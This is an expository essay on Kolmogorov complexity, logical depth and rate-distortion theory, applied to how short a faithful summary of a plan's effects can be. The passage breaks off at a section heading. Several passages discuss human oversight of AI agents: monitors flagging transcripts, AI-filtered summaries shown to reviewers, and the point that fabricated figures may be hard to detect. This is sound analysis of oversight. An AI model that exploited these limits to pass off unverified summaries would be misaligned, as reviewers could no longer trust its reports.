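# Logical depth and rate-distortion theory: how short a faithful summary of a plan's consequences can be

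## Summaries of a plan's effects, and the tools for measuring their length

Algorithmic information theory and rate-distortion theory are branches of the mathematics of information that deal with the length of descriptions. Algorithmic information theory concerns the shortest computer program that reproduces an object exactly, while rate-distortion theory concerns the shortest message from which a reader can rebuild the object to within some tolerated error. Both bear on an everyday problem in government and management, where a person who must approve a plan usually reads only a short account of its effects, which leaves some of them out.

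Suppose an official has to sign a change to the rules of a government benefit, and the change affects one million households and harms 10,000 of them. In principle the official could ask for a complete list of effects, with a 1 for each household the change harms and a 0 for each one it doesn't. That list would be one million bits long, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A real list would also include sums of money, dates and knock-on effects, but one bit per household is enough to show the difficulty and keeps the arithmetic simple.

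The list is the plan's consequence record, a full description of what the plan brings about, written as a string x of n = 1,000,000 bits. The summary, s, is the shorter message from which the official judges the plan. Its rate is the number of bits it uses, in total or per bit of the record, so a 10,000-bit summary of the household record has a rate of 0.01 bits per household. A distortion measure is a rule that assigns a number to how badly the summary misrepresents the record, and there are many such rules. If the summary is "the change harms nobody", a rule that counts wrong entries finds 10,000 errors in a million, an error rate of 1%, which looks excellent. A rule that compares totals gives a perfect score to the summary "the change harms 10,000 households", although it doesn't help anyone find which households are harmed.

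### Why reviewers read summaries

Officials have always worked from summaries, but plans now arrive faster. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Gemini, Google's large language model, draft federal regulations. The department's general counsel told colleagues that a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes, and one employee left a demonstration with the impression that the staff's job would be to proofread Gemini's output. Agencies also use AI to analyse the thousands of public comments that some proposed rules attract, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

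Inside the companies that build AI systems, the imbalance between output and readers is far greater. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects figures that the companies have published about themselves. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week of work by AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks on their own). People read about 50 of them, after AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people see about 0.0001 per cent of agent activity, or less. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does.

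Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents at work. Many of them checked the agent's plan, the test results or the agent's own account of its changes as stand-ins for the code. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the interviewers, and all were regular users, so the interviews are better evidence of how the habit works than of how common it is. The habit can let errors through. In one of the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small errors with large effects when they checked a display of an agent's steps interspersed with summaries.

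Sometimes the reviewer fixes the rate in advance. In 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, used the chatbot ChatGPT to sort humanities grants for cancellation. The prompt, which The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reproduces, asked whether a grant related at all to diversity, equity and inclusion, and demanded an answer of less than 120 characters that began with yes or no. At eight bits a character, that is a rate of under 960 bits per grant. The staff did not tell ChatGPT how they defined the term, so nobody had settled what would count as a wrong answer. The procedure had a rate and no distortion measure. (The judge struck the cancellations down for viewpoint discrimination and want of authority, and the length of the answers was not among those grounds.)

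### Entropy and mutual information

The older of the two theories starts from a sender, a receiver and a random source of messages whose probabilities both of them know. In 1948 Claude Shannon asked how many bits the sender needs on average to report what the source has produced. The answer is the entropy of the source, which Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe as the average amount of information that an observer gains on learning the outcome. For outcomes x with probabilities p(x), the formula is

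H(X) = Σ p(x) · log2(1/p(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, since nobody learns anything from watching it land. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

A sender can use less than one bit per toss on average by reporting several tosses together. Suppose the sender groups tosses of the nine-in-ten coin in pairs and writes 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads, and 111 for two tails. No code word is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where one ends. Two heads come up 81 per cent of the time and take a single digit, and the average is 1.29 bits per pair, or about 0.65 per toss. Longer groups can lower the average per toss further. By Shannon's noiseless coding theorem, the average length of the best code for a group lies between the group's entropy and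 that entropy plus one bit. For 100 tosses of this coin, that is between 46.9 and 47.9 bits, so no code can report the tosses exactly in fewer than 46.9 bits on average.

Measuring the information in an inexact report requires a second quantity, mutual information. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin toss and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the report, the listener's uncertainty about the toss is one bit. Afterward it is 0.47 bits, the entropy of a coin that lands on one side nine times in ten. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the toss and the report, which is the average number of bits someone gains about one by learning the other. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is symmetric, so the toss is as informative about the report as the report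 is about the toss.

If the toss is the record and the report is the summary, two theorems apply. The mutual information between summary and record cannot exceed the average number of bits in the summary, so a low rate limits what any reader can learn, however well the summary is worded. By the data processing inequality, reworking the report without looking at the coin again cannot raise the mutual information. When AI systems filter agents' transcripts, other systems summarise the result and a person reads the summary, each layer that works only from the one before it can lose information about what the agents did but cannot restore any. It can still make the remaining information easier to use, which mutual information does not measure.

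Entropy and mutual information are averages, which limits their use for judging a single plan. A single message can leave its reader less certain than before, as Grünwald and Vitányi show with a small example. The same can happen to someone reviewing plans. For example, an inspector might raise an alarm over two plans in every hundred, where plans without an alarm are always sound and plans with one are sound half the time. Before the inspection, the reviewer can be 99 per cent sure that any given plan is sound, and the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits. After an alarm, the uncertainty rises to a full bit. The alarm was obviously worth having, but its information content, by Shannon's definition, is negative, and only the average over all plans is positive.

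An average can also understate how much information a reader needs. A source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if each message is as long as a novel. One bit is enough only when the receiver already has both texts and needs to know which was sent, so an official who has seen neither would learn nothing from it.

### Kolmogorov complexity

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a way to measure the information in an individual object without using probabilities. Kolmogorov remarked that the probabilistic definition of information suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it is unclear how to apply it to a novel. This measure, now called Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops.

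Regular strings have low complexity. A program that prints a million zeros needs only the number one million and an instruction to repeat the zero. The first million binary digits of π look patternless, but a short program can print them too. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so the best program is essentially a print instruction followed by the whole string.

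The household record can fall almost anywhere in this range, even with the number of harmed households fixed at 10,000. If the change harms exactly those households whose six-digit register number ends in 00, one line of code prints the record. If the 10,000 harmed households follow no pattern, the program has to contain the equivalent of a list of them, which takes about 81,000 bits. Most real rules lie in between. A benefit rule may harm households with a particular mix of income, rent and number of children, and then the text of the rule together with the benefits register determines the whole record. A reader who already holds the register needs only K(x|y) bits, where the conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. This can be as small as the rule itself. The plan is then a very short and perfectly accurate description of its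 own consequences for anyone who has time to run it, and logical depth measures how long that takes.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Suppose one person measures complexity in Java and another in LISP. Adding a LISP program that translates Java into LISP turns any Java program for x into a LISP program for x. The same translator works for every x, so the LISP complexity of x exceeds the Java complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, and the same holds in the other direction. Because this limit doesn't grow with x, the difference hardly matters for long strings. It can matter a great deal for short ones, since a translator may be many thousands of bits long. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore meaningful for a million-bit record but close to meaningless for a 120-character answer.

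A more serious drawback is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose such a program existed and was c bits long. We could add a loop, perhaps a thousand bits long, that goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first whose complexity is more than c + 10,000 bits. Such a string must exist, because only finitely many programs are c + 10,000 bits or shorter. The combined program would then be about c + 1,000 bits long and print a string that no program of c + 10,000 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. Upper limits on K(x) are still easy to find, for example with a file compressor, because K(x) is at most the length of any program that prints x. But in general nobody can be sure that a shorter program doesn't exist.

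### Too few short programs

For most strings there is nothing to find, and a simple count proves it. A program is itself a string of bits. There is one string of length 0 (the empty one), there are two of length 1, four of length 2, and in general 2^k of length k. To shorten an n-bit string by more than ten bits, a program must have at most n − 11 bits. The number of programs that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1.

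Each program prints at most one string, so the 2^(n−10) − 1 programs shorter than n − 10 bits can print at most that many strings. Since there are 2^n strings of length n, the share that can be shortened by more than ten bits is less than 2^(n−10)/2^n, or one in 1,024. When n = 12, for example, the only programs short enough are the empty one, 0 and 1, so at most three of the 4,096 strings can be shortened this much. Fewer than one in a million strings can be shortened by more than twenty bits.

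The argument depends only on the number of short strings, so it holds for any language, any compression method, and any AI system that writes the description, however capable.

A particular record may still be compressible, because records of real plans are far from typical million-bit strings. About half the bits in a typical string are ones, so a record with only 10,000 ones belongs to a tiny and very compressible minority. But the same counting argument applies within that minority. If we number every record with exactly 10,000 harmed households, each record's number is a description of it. Fewer than one in 1,024 of these records has a description more than ten bits shorter than the longest of these numbers. Knowing that harm is rare therefore shortens the description, but only a pattern in who is harmed will shorten it further.

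The same reasoning applies to inexact summaries. There are fewer than 2^960 possible summaries under 960 bits long, but 2^1,000,000 possible records of a million households. If every record has a summary, each summary must cover more than 2^999,040 records on average. Wording can't change this, but the writer can choose which records share a summary, and should group those that the reader would treat alike.

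### Records and forecasts

So far the record has been a fact that one could look up, but it does not exist yet when the official signs. At that point there is only a forecast, which is a probability distribution over all the records that the plan might produce. Some plans are close to deterministic. For example, a rule applied to a known register may have only one possible immediate result. Once people respond to the rule by moving, working more or appealing, many records are possible.

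A forecast and a record can differ greatly in complexity. A forecast f is a mathematical function, so it has its own Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes it. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that if records are drawn at random from a computable forecast, their average Kolmogorov complexity is at least the forecast's entropy and exceeds it by at most K(f) plus a constant. A simple forecast can therefore produce records that each need a very long description. Conversely, a forecast that gives all its probability to a single complicated record has zero entropy but is at least as complex as that record, because the record can be computed from the forecast.

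Three forecasts for the benefit change show how this affects summaries. In the first, every household independently runs a one per cent risk of harm. In the second, there is a one per cent chance that the new payment system fails and harms all million households, and a 99 per cent chance that it harms none. The third is a patternless list of 10,000 households that the change will certainly harm. The expected number of harmed households is 10,000 in all three, so a summary that gives only this number does not distinguish them. Their entropies are about 81,000 bits, less than a tenth of a bit, and zero. Many officials would worry most about the second forecast, though one short sentence states it completely, because entropy measures how much there is to report regardless of how much is at stake.

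A faithful summary of a forecast has to leave the reader with roughly the same probabilities as the full forecast for the events on which the decision depends, including joint events such as "more than half of all households suffer at once". The theorems do not establish this on their own; it comes from applying them to the official's position. Averages are not enough, as the three forecasts show, and neither is a million-line annex with the exact risk to every household. The first two forecasts would have identical annexes, with one per cent on each line, but they differ in whether the harms occur together. In the first, the total will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 10,000, and in the second it will never be near that number.

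The distortion measure must then compare the forecast f with the distribution g that the reader forms from the summary. One standard candidate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(f‖g) = Σ f(x) · log2(f(x)/g(x)), which is zero only when the two agree everywhere. It suits the review of risky plans because it is infinite whenever the reader comes away believing that something is impossible and the forecast gives it any probability. A summary of the second forecast that omitted the system failure would therefore have infinite divergence. But the measure also treats every difference between records as equally worth knowing, including which of two neighbouring households lost its payment, which the official may not care about.

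A summary can reproduce a forecast perfectly, but it cannot correct errors in the forecast. Rate and distortion describe how the forecast is conveyed to the reader. How well the forecast matches what happens depends on the forecaster's model of the world.

### What sets the limit

These tools support three answers to what limits how short a faithful summary can be. The first is the reader's computing time, because a short description helps only if the reader has time to work out the plan's effects from it before the decision is due. The second is what the reader cares about, because the number of bits a summary needs depends on which errors the reader will tolerate. The third is the amount of pattern in the record, because a summary can state a regularity briefly but can only list what follows no rule.

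## The view that computing time sets the limit: logical depth

If the rules of the world are known and leave nothing to chance, a plan is a complete description of its own effects. For the benefit change, the first month's losses follow at once from the rule and the register, but later losses depend on how households and landlords respond. Suppose that fixed rules govern these responses, and that a program applying them to the register needs 10^15 steps to print the million-bit record of who is worse off after five years. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take more than eleven days to run the program, but the official has to sign tomorrow.

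On this view, the official already has all the information but is short of time. Given the plan, the rules and the register, the record has a Kolmogorov complexity close to zero, so a summary adds nothing by that measure, and its whole value is the eleven days it saves. Slides from the HPC User Forum (2013), a meeting on high-performance computing, call this predicament "the irony of inscrutability". Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, makes a related point about complexity in general. A short program can produce output that looks tangled, and a reader who lacks the computing time to run the program needs a longer description. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests that this description's length is one way to understand the complexity that a human observer experiences.

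### When chance plays a part

Few plans are fully deterministic. When chance affects the outcome, the record needs another log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. An outcome with a probability of one half adds one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten. If each household independently has a one per cent risk of harm, every harmed household adds 6.64 bits and every unharmed one adds 0.0145. With 10,000 harmed households in a million, the total is the 81,000 bits given earlier.

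No amount of computing removes this minimum length. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) gives the example of a coin that lands on one side twice as often as on the other. With high probability, the shortest way to report a long run of tosses is to give the number of heads and then the run's position in a list of all runs with that many heads. This takes about 0.92 bits per toss, however fast the reader computes.

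The view still holds despite this complication, because the official signs when only a forecast is possible, and the plan and the rules fully determine the forecast even when they don't determine the record. Working out the forecast's probabilities can take far longer than working out a single record, since the obvious method is to run the model thousands of times and count the outcomes. An official who has the model but too little time to compute the forecast is in the same position as before.

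### Bennett's definition

In the 1970s, Charles Bennett of IBM Research proposed a measure of the work behind a string and called it logical depth. He started with the running time of the shortest program that prints the string. Semenov and colleagues describe a flaw in this first attempt. The shortest program may be slow and only a few bits shorter than a much faster one. A tiny change to the string can then make the fast program the shortest, and the measured depth drops sharply. To remedy this, Bennett took all the programs for a string into account and gave the short ones more weight.

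Imagine a computer that gets its program from a series of fair coin tosses. A particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2^−k, so each extra bit halves its chance. The algorithmic probability of a string x, written P(x), is the chance that this computer prints x and then halts. P_t(x) is the chance that it does so within t steps. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, calls x "t-deep with b bits of confidence" if

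P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^−b.

In words, programs that finish within t steps supply less than a fraction 2^−b of the string's algorithmic probability.

Suppose a string has only two programs, one that is 1,000 bits long and takes 10^15 steps, and another that is 1,020 bits long and takes a second. The fast program is 2^20 times less likely to come up, so it supplies about a millionth of the string's probability. The string is therefore deep with 20 bits of confidence for any t between one second's worth of steps and 10^15. Bennett interprets this as a statistical test, in which the claim that the string arose quickly is about as unlikely as twenty tails in a row.

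A second definition, which is easier to apply to summaries, considers programs individually. A string is t-deep with b bits of confidence if every program that prints it in fewer than t steps can be compressed by at least b bits. The reasoning is that such a program is a poor explanation of the string because it contains at least b bits of assumptions that a shorter program could do without.

*On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) proves that a string with a given depth under the second definition has the same depth under the first, with a confidence that differs by little more than the logarithm of b. Its result in the other direction is looser. Bennett allows that some strings might have many long, fast programs that together carry a good deal of probability, but no short, fast program. Nobody has proved that such strings exist, and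 the difference between the definitions doesn't matter in what follows.

The confidence parameter can make an enormous difference to a string's depth. Antunes and colleagues construct a sequence of strings whose depth, at a suitable confidence for each, grows faster than any computable function. If the parameter rises by a single bit, the depth falls to something a computer can easily calculate. In the review of a plan, the parameter is roughly the number of extra bits that the reader accepts in exchange for a faster answer. It is sensible to quote the whole trade-off between bits and time, because a single figure for depth can mislead badly.

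### Which strings are deep

A record of a million coin tosses is shallow, because its shortest program is a print instruction, which runs fast. A string of a million zeros is shallow too, because a short loop prints it almost at once. The two strings are at opposite ends of the Kolmogorov complexity scale, but neither has the long computation behind it that makes a string deep. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) notes, however, that a string of n zeros can be deep if the number n is deep, though never very deep in relation to the string's length.

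Bennett gives the digits of π as an example of a string that may be deep. The second million digits look random, but a short program can print them by computing two million digits and discarding the first half. No known program is both short and fast enough to count as a shortcut, but somebody may yet find one, so the digits' depth remains unproven. Their depth would be modest even so, because *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) notes that a computer can produce the digits of π in polynomial time, with work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits.

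The last example shows that two shallow strings can form a deep pair. The operation XOR combines two strings of the same length by writing a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree, so 0110 and 1100 give 1010. If x is a deep string and r is a random one, the result y, on its own, is as random as r, so y and r are both almost certainly shallow. But applying XOR to y and r quickly recovers x, so the pair is deep. Bennett explains that y is deep relative to r, meaning that every nearly shortest program that computes y from r is slow. A reviewer who wants to know how much work a document contains has to consider it together with whatever the reader already has.

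In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if a computer that receives it as input runs for a long time and eventually stops. Such an object determines the computation but contains no evidence that anyone has carried it out, and it may be shallow. A plan, such as the text of a benefit rule, is ambitious in this sense, while the record of the rule's effects after five years may be deep.

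### The slow growth law

Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow string into a deep one, and that a fast probabilistic process can do so only with low probability. This is the slow growth law, and a version of it for summaries takes a few lines to prove.

Suppose that a reader has a procedure, c bits long, that turns the summary s into the record x in a short time t′. Suppose also that x is t-deep with b bits of confidence. Now take any program p that prints the summary in fewer than t − t′ steps. Running p and then the reader's procedure prints x in fewer than t steps. The combined program has |p| + c bits, where |p| is the length of p, and because x is deep, it must be compressible by at least b bits. So some description of the combined program has at most |p| + c − b bits. The same description, plus a fixed instruction to cut off the reader's procedure at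 the end, also describes p. Hence p is compressible by about b − c bits. Since p could be any fast program for the summary, the summary is itself deep, with about b − c bits of confidence. (The argument ignores small overheads. Bennett's general version allows for a polynomial change in the time and for a loss of confidence of about log b bits plus a constant.)

The proof still holds if all the programs can consult what the reader already has, as long as depth is measured relative to that information. In the benefit change example, suppose the five-year record is deep with 40,000 bits of confidence, relative to the plan, the rules and the register, for any time up to 10^15 steps. If the official rebuilds the record from the summary with a fast 1,000-bit procedure, the summary must be deep with about 39,000 bits of confidence. The law is a theorem, while treating the official as a fast program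 and the effects as one deep string is an application of it to plan review.

A writer, human or machine, who has neither run the model nor obtained results from someone who did cannot produce such a summary except by extraordinary luck. But a reader can't easily use this fact to detect a fake, because a deep string may look no different from noise to a fast test, and proving that a string is deep can take exponential effort. An official who receives 40,000 bits of invented figures may have no quick way to tell, from the figures alone, that nobody ran the model.

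### Why a one-word verdict is shallow

A short message cannot carry much evidence of the computation behind it. A program little more than k bits long can print a k-bit message, so the coin-fed computer prints the message quickly with a probability of at least about 2^−k. Since the message's total probability can't exceed 1, fast programs supply a fraction of at least about 2^−k of that total, and the message cannot be deep with more than about k bits of confidence. Antunes and colleagues give a sharper limit of about k − K(s) bits for a k-bit message s, beyond which its depth is just the time needed to print it.

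A verdict of "approve" or "reject" is one bit, so it is no better evidence of the work behind it than a coin flip. For example, in September 2026, as Sunehag recounts, OpenAI reported that roughly 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours and generated about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to settle whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time under a smooth external force. The agents produced a proof that they can, but someone who had done no mathematics could also have answered "yes".

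Verdicts can still be useful, but a reader who relies on one is relying on evidence from elsewhere, such as the sender's past accuracy or an audit of the process. Bennett puts the length at which depth becomes reasonably robust at a few thousand bits. The answers in the grant reviews described earlier, at less than 120 characters, are well below that length and too short to provide such evidence themselves.

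The limit applies to confidence, not time. Bennett compares a short deep string to a microscopic fossil, which can be good evidence of an arbitrarily long evolution. A report of 10,000 bits could in principle contain overwhelming evidence of a computation longer than the age of the universe. Whether a reader could check that evidence quickly is a separate question, and a later section compares the available methods.

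### How many bits a hurried reader needs

In the closing remarks of his 1965 paper on complexity, Kolmogorov wrote that his measure did not account for how hard it is to get from the program to the object, and that he would study a version that did. According to Semenov and colleagues, he never published more on the subject. The version he had in mind is now standard and is called the time-bounded complexity of x, written K^T(x). It is the length of the shortest program that prints x within T steps, and it falls as T grows until it reaches the ordinary complexity K(x).

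In 1979 Leonard Adleman gave an informal example, which Semenov and colleagues repeat. The largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1 has a very short description, namely the words that have just described it. To get from those words to the number, a reader has to factorise 2^136 + 1, which took a great deal of work at the time. A reader in a hurry would rather be given the digits. (A modern laptop finds the factor in moments, which is a reminder that a string can seem deep only because nobody has found the shortcut yet.)

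The gap between K^T(x) and K(x) can be almost the whole length of the string. Fix a length n and a time limit T. By the counting argument from the previous section, there are too few programs shorter than n bits to print every n-bit string, so these programs fail to print at least one n-bit string within T steps. Let x be the first such string in alphabetical order.

For n = 3, there are eight three-bit strings and seven shorter programs. If the only three-bit strings these programs print within the time limit are 000, 001 and 100, then x is 010.

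By construction, no program shorter than n bits prints x within T steps, so K^T(x) is at least n. But x also has a very short description, because a program can run every program shorter than n bits for T steps, cross off the strings they print and output the first n-bit string left. The program needs only this search procedure and the numbers n and T. With n = 1,000,000 and T = 10^15, the two numbers take a few dozen bits and the procedure perhaps a few thousand. The ordinary complexity of x is therefore a few thousand bits. A reader limited to T steps, about eleven days on a computer that performs a billion steps a second, needs a million bits, so for this reader no exact summary is shorter than the full record. The theorem holds for any time limit that a program can compute from n.

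An obvious objection is that no real plan has such a record, because the search program would run nearly 2^1,000,000 other programs. Bennett constructs a provably deep string in a similar way, and he describes running such an algorithm as "utterly nonphysical". The proof shows that the gap can exist but does not estimate its size for a housing market or a tax change. Bennett argues that if a system can be simulated in time t, the slow growth law makes it unlikely that the system has produced anything much deeper than t, so the running time of the fastest simulation is a rough upper limit on that depth.

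Proving a lower bound on depth is much harder, because it requires showing that no equally simple program is faster. For machines with limited memory, the question is tied to an open problem, whether P equals PSPACE. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE is the class that it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If the two were equal, a program could predict in polynomial time the outcome of every exponentially long computation that uses little memory. Most specialists believe the classes are different. Many also believe that strong pseudorandom generators exist. These are programs that stretch a short seed into a long output that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. If they exist, Bennett concludes, physical systems that can act as computers can produce extremely deep outputs. The claim that the effects of real plans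 are deep thus depends on conjectures that are widely believed but unproved. So does the related idea of computational irreducibility, the property of a process whose outcome nobody can find in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes.

### Whose steps count

A time limit of T steps means little until someone specifies the computer. Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a constant from one programming language to another, but running times can change far more. Bennett gives the example of a machine that needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to simulate t steps of another. A computation that takes the second machine a billion steps would take the first about 10^18. At a billion steps a second, the second machine would finish in one second and the first in about 32 years. A theory that tolerates such a difference cannot be used to predict whether a summary will be ready by an official's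 deadline.

Semenov and colleagues note that the dependence disappears if the time limits are astronomically large, but no real reader has that much time. A better reply is to define the value for a particular reader instead of looking for a universal answer. Sunehag measures the length of descriptions on one fixed reference machine but counts work in the particular system under evaluation. K^T(x) then has a definite value for a given person with a given computer and a given number of days.

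In this approach, it matters what counts as part of the reader. Sunehag calls the dividing line the system boundary. An official who works with an AI assistant could count it as part of the reader, which raises T enormously and shortens the summary the pair needs. But the official still has to read what the assistant writes, and thinks only at human speed. If the review is meant to let a human judge the plan, the relevant boundary is between the assistant and the official.

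### What can be calculated

Logical depth is uncomputable, for the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity is. With enough effort, one can prove that a deep string is deep, but not that a shallow string is shallow, because a string that looks like noise may be the output of a short program that runs very slowly and that nobody has thought of. No analyst can therefore certify to the official that a long list of exceptions in an annex has no hidden rule behind it.

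Some researchers approximate logical depth. *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* (2010) compresses a string and measures how long the decompression takes. This is easy to do, but common file compressors detect regularities that they can undo quickly. They would detect none in the digits of π and would treat them like coin tosses, so the method can miss the kind of depth that matters here.

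Other variants keep the theorems but use weaker computers. One measures depth in bits as K^T(x) − K(x), the number of extra bits a reader needs because computing time is limited to T. A reviewer would most like to know this quantity, though it still contains the uncomputable K(x). Doty and Moser observe in *Feasible Depth* that some polynomial-time versions need unproved assumptions even to show that deep strings exist, and that not all of these versions obey a slow growth law.

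Doty and Moser offer two replacements. The first uses finite-state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory, read one bit at a time and write as they go. A sequence is deep if, for every size of machine, some larger machine can rebuild infinitely many of the sequence's opening segments from inputs that are shorter, by at least a fixed share of the segment's length, than those machines of the original size need. Under the second definition, a sequence is deep if a predictor with more time predicts it better. Under both, trivial and random sequences are shallow, and deep sequences can be proved to exist without any unproved assumption.

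Both also have a slow growth law, but only for restricted kinds of transformation. In the finite-state case, the law covers only transformations by finite-state machines that lose no information. *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* (2010) proves a similar law for another polynomial-time version and has to restrict the transformations in the same way. A weaker notion of depth therefore gives a law that applies only to weaker readers. These theorems show that the idea of depth doesn't depend on uncomputable quantities, but because they are about infinite sequences, they don't provide a number for a particular record of a million households.

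### A summary as stored work

On this view, a good summary consists of results that the reader would otherwise have to compute. Sunehag calls such material "work-reducing information", meaning retained information that reduces the minimum work needed to reach the same output. For example, a chess endgame table lists the result of every position with only a few pieces left. The rules of chess already determine these results, so the table adds no information in Kolmogorov's sense. Building the table takes a great deal of work, but a chess program can then look up a result with very little.

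The same approach works for the benefit change. Suppose most of the 10^15 steps go into finding the rent on which tenants and landlords settle in each of 2,000 districts. Once the rents are known, working out a household's outcome takes about 1,000 steps, and computing the whole record takes a second. A table of 2,000 rents at 20 bits each is 40,000 bits long, one twenty-fifth of the record, and it replaces eleven days of computing. If the record is deep with 40,000 bits of confidence, as assumed above, no summary that allows an equally quick reconstruction can be much shorter. The numbers are invented, but in many models a few quantities are hard to find and many others follow easily from them.

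Readers differ in how much they have already worked out. In Sunehag's example, a chess expert understands at a glance a position that a novice can understand only after long calculation. Similarly, an official who has reviewed twenty changes to the same benefit may know roughly how rents will respond, and so need a much shorter table. In the terms of the slow growth law, the record is less deep relative to what this official already knows.

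A summary can also save work on later decisions. Bennett calls an object "wise" if it is deep and makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects shallow for anyone who has it. Sunehag applies a similar standard to the Navier–Stokes proof. By that standard, the proof improves people's grasp of mathematics if its methods reduce their work on related problems, and the amount of computing behind it doesn't settle whether they will. One early sign that they could was a paper posted the next day, which used a language model to inspect the formal version of the proof and built a further result on it.

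Stored work is useful only for the questions it was stored for. An endgame table is no help in the opening. With a table of district rents, the official can quickly see who will be worse off, but the table is little help in working out how many families will have to change schools.

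## The view that the reviewer's concerns set the limit: rate-distortion theory

On the second view, the reader's questions also determine how long a summary has to be. A reader who needs one number can use a summary of a few bits, while one who needs every household's outcome may need tens of thousands. Claude Shannon made this idea mathematically exact, introducing it in 1948 and developing it in 1959 into what is now called rate-distortion theory.

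In *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, Shannon (1959) describes a distortion measure as a table of penalties. Each entry is the penalty when the source produces letter i and the receiver gets letter j. For one household in the benefit change, the table has four entries. The two for correct reports are normally zero. The other two are the penalties for showing a harmed household as unharmed and for showing an unharmed household as harmed. The distortion of a summary is the average penalty per household. Shannon showed that if the reader tolerates an average distortion of D, the source can be treated as if it produced information at a lower rate, R(D).

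### Shannon's function

Let X be the record and Y the picture of it that the reader builds from the summary. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(X;Y),

where the minimum is over all ways of producing Y from X that keep the average distortion at or below D. It may seem odd to minimise the information that the reader receives. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, explains that whatever the picture reveals about the record must have come through the message, so the mutual information is the cost of the message in bits. The limit on distortion protects the quality, and the minimum finds the cheapest message that respects it.

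The first half of Shannon's theorem is that no summary with average distortion D can use fewer than R(D) bits per entry. Suppose a summary of nR bits lets the reader reconstruct n independent entries with average distortion D. By the data processing inequality, the reconstruction contains no more information about the record than the summary does, which is at most nR bits. Because the entries are independent, this information is at least the sum of the information about each entry. By the definition of the function R(D), an entry with distortion D_i contributes at least R(D_i) bits. This function is convex, so describing some entries precisely and others carelessly never takes fewer bits than describing them all at the average distortion. The sum is therefore at least nR(D), so the rate R is at least R(D).

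The second half is that summaries almost as short as R(D) exist. Suppose exactly 10,000 of a million households are harmed, and the official wants a list of 100,000 households that includes all of them. Before anyone knows the record, the writer and the official agree on a numbered book of random lists of 100,000 households. The chance that a random list includes all 10,000 harmed households is about one in 2^33,900. If the book has 2^33,910 lists, about a thousand of them should work, and the chance that none does is about e^−1,000. The writer finds one that works and sends its number, which takes 33,910 bits. In the general proof, a random picture fits a typical record with probability about 2^(−n·I(X;Y)), so a book of slightly more than 2^(n·I(X;Y)) pictures is enough.

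The book in this argument would have far more lists than there are atoms in the observable universe. The theorem gives the minimum length of a summary when the writer and the reader have unlimited computing power, and practical methods may need more bits. The previous view's concern about computing time therefore applies here too, but limited time can only add bits to R(D), which is a minimum for any reader.

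When each entry is a 1 with probability p and the measure counts wrong entries, the function has a simple formula. Write H(p) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Then

R(D) = H(p) − H(D)

as long as D is smaller than both p and 1 − p, and zero for larger D. The reason is that a reader who has the picture could recover the exact record from a list of the picture's errors. If a share D of the entries is wrong, this list takes at most H(D) bits per entry. The exact record takes H(p), so the picture must have supplied at least the difference.

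The formula gives a limit for long records, and short ones need more bits per entry for the same error rate. Krishnamachari considers a one-bit summary of two tosses of a fair coin. Reporting the first toss and letting the reader assume that the second was the same gets a quarter of the tosses wrong on average, and no one-bit summary does better. For very long runs, the same error rate requires only 0.189 bits per toss, against 0.5 in this example. The extra rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the record. For a million households, with errors limited to 0.5 per cent and a one-in-a-hundred chance allowed of exceeding that, Krishnamachari's formula adds about 1,500 bits to a minimum of 35,400, a small correction at the scale of a national benefit.

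### One record under seven standards

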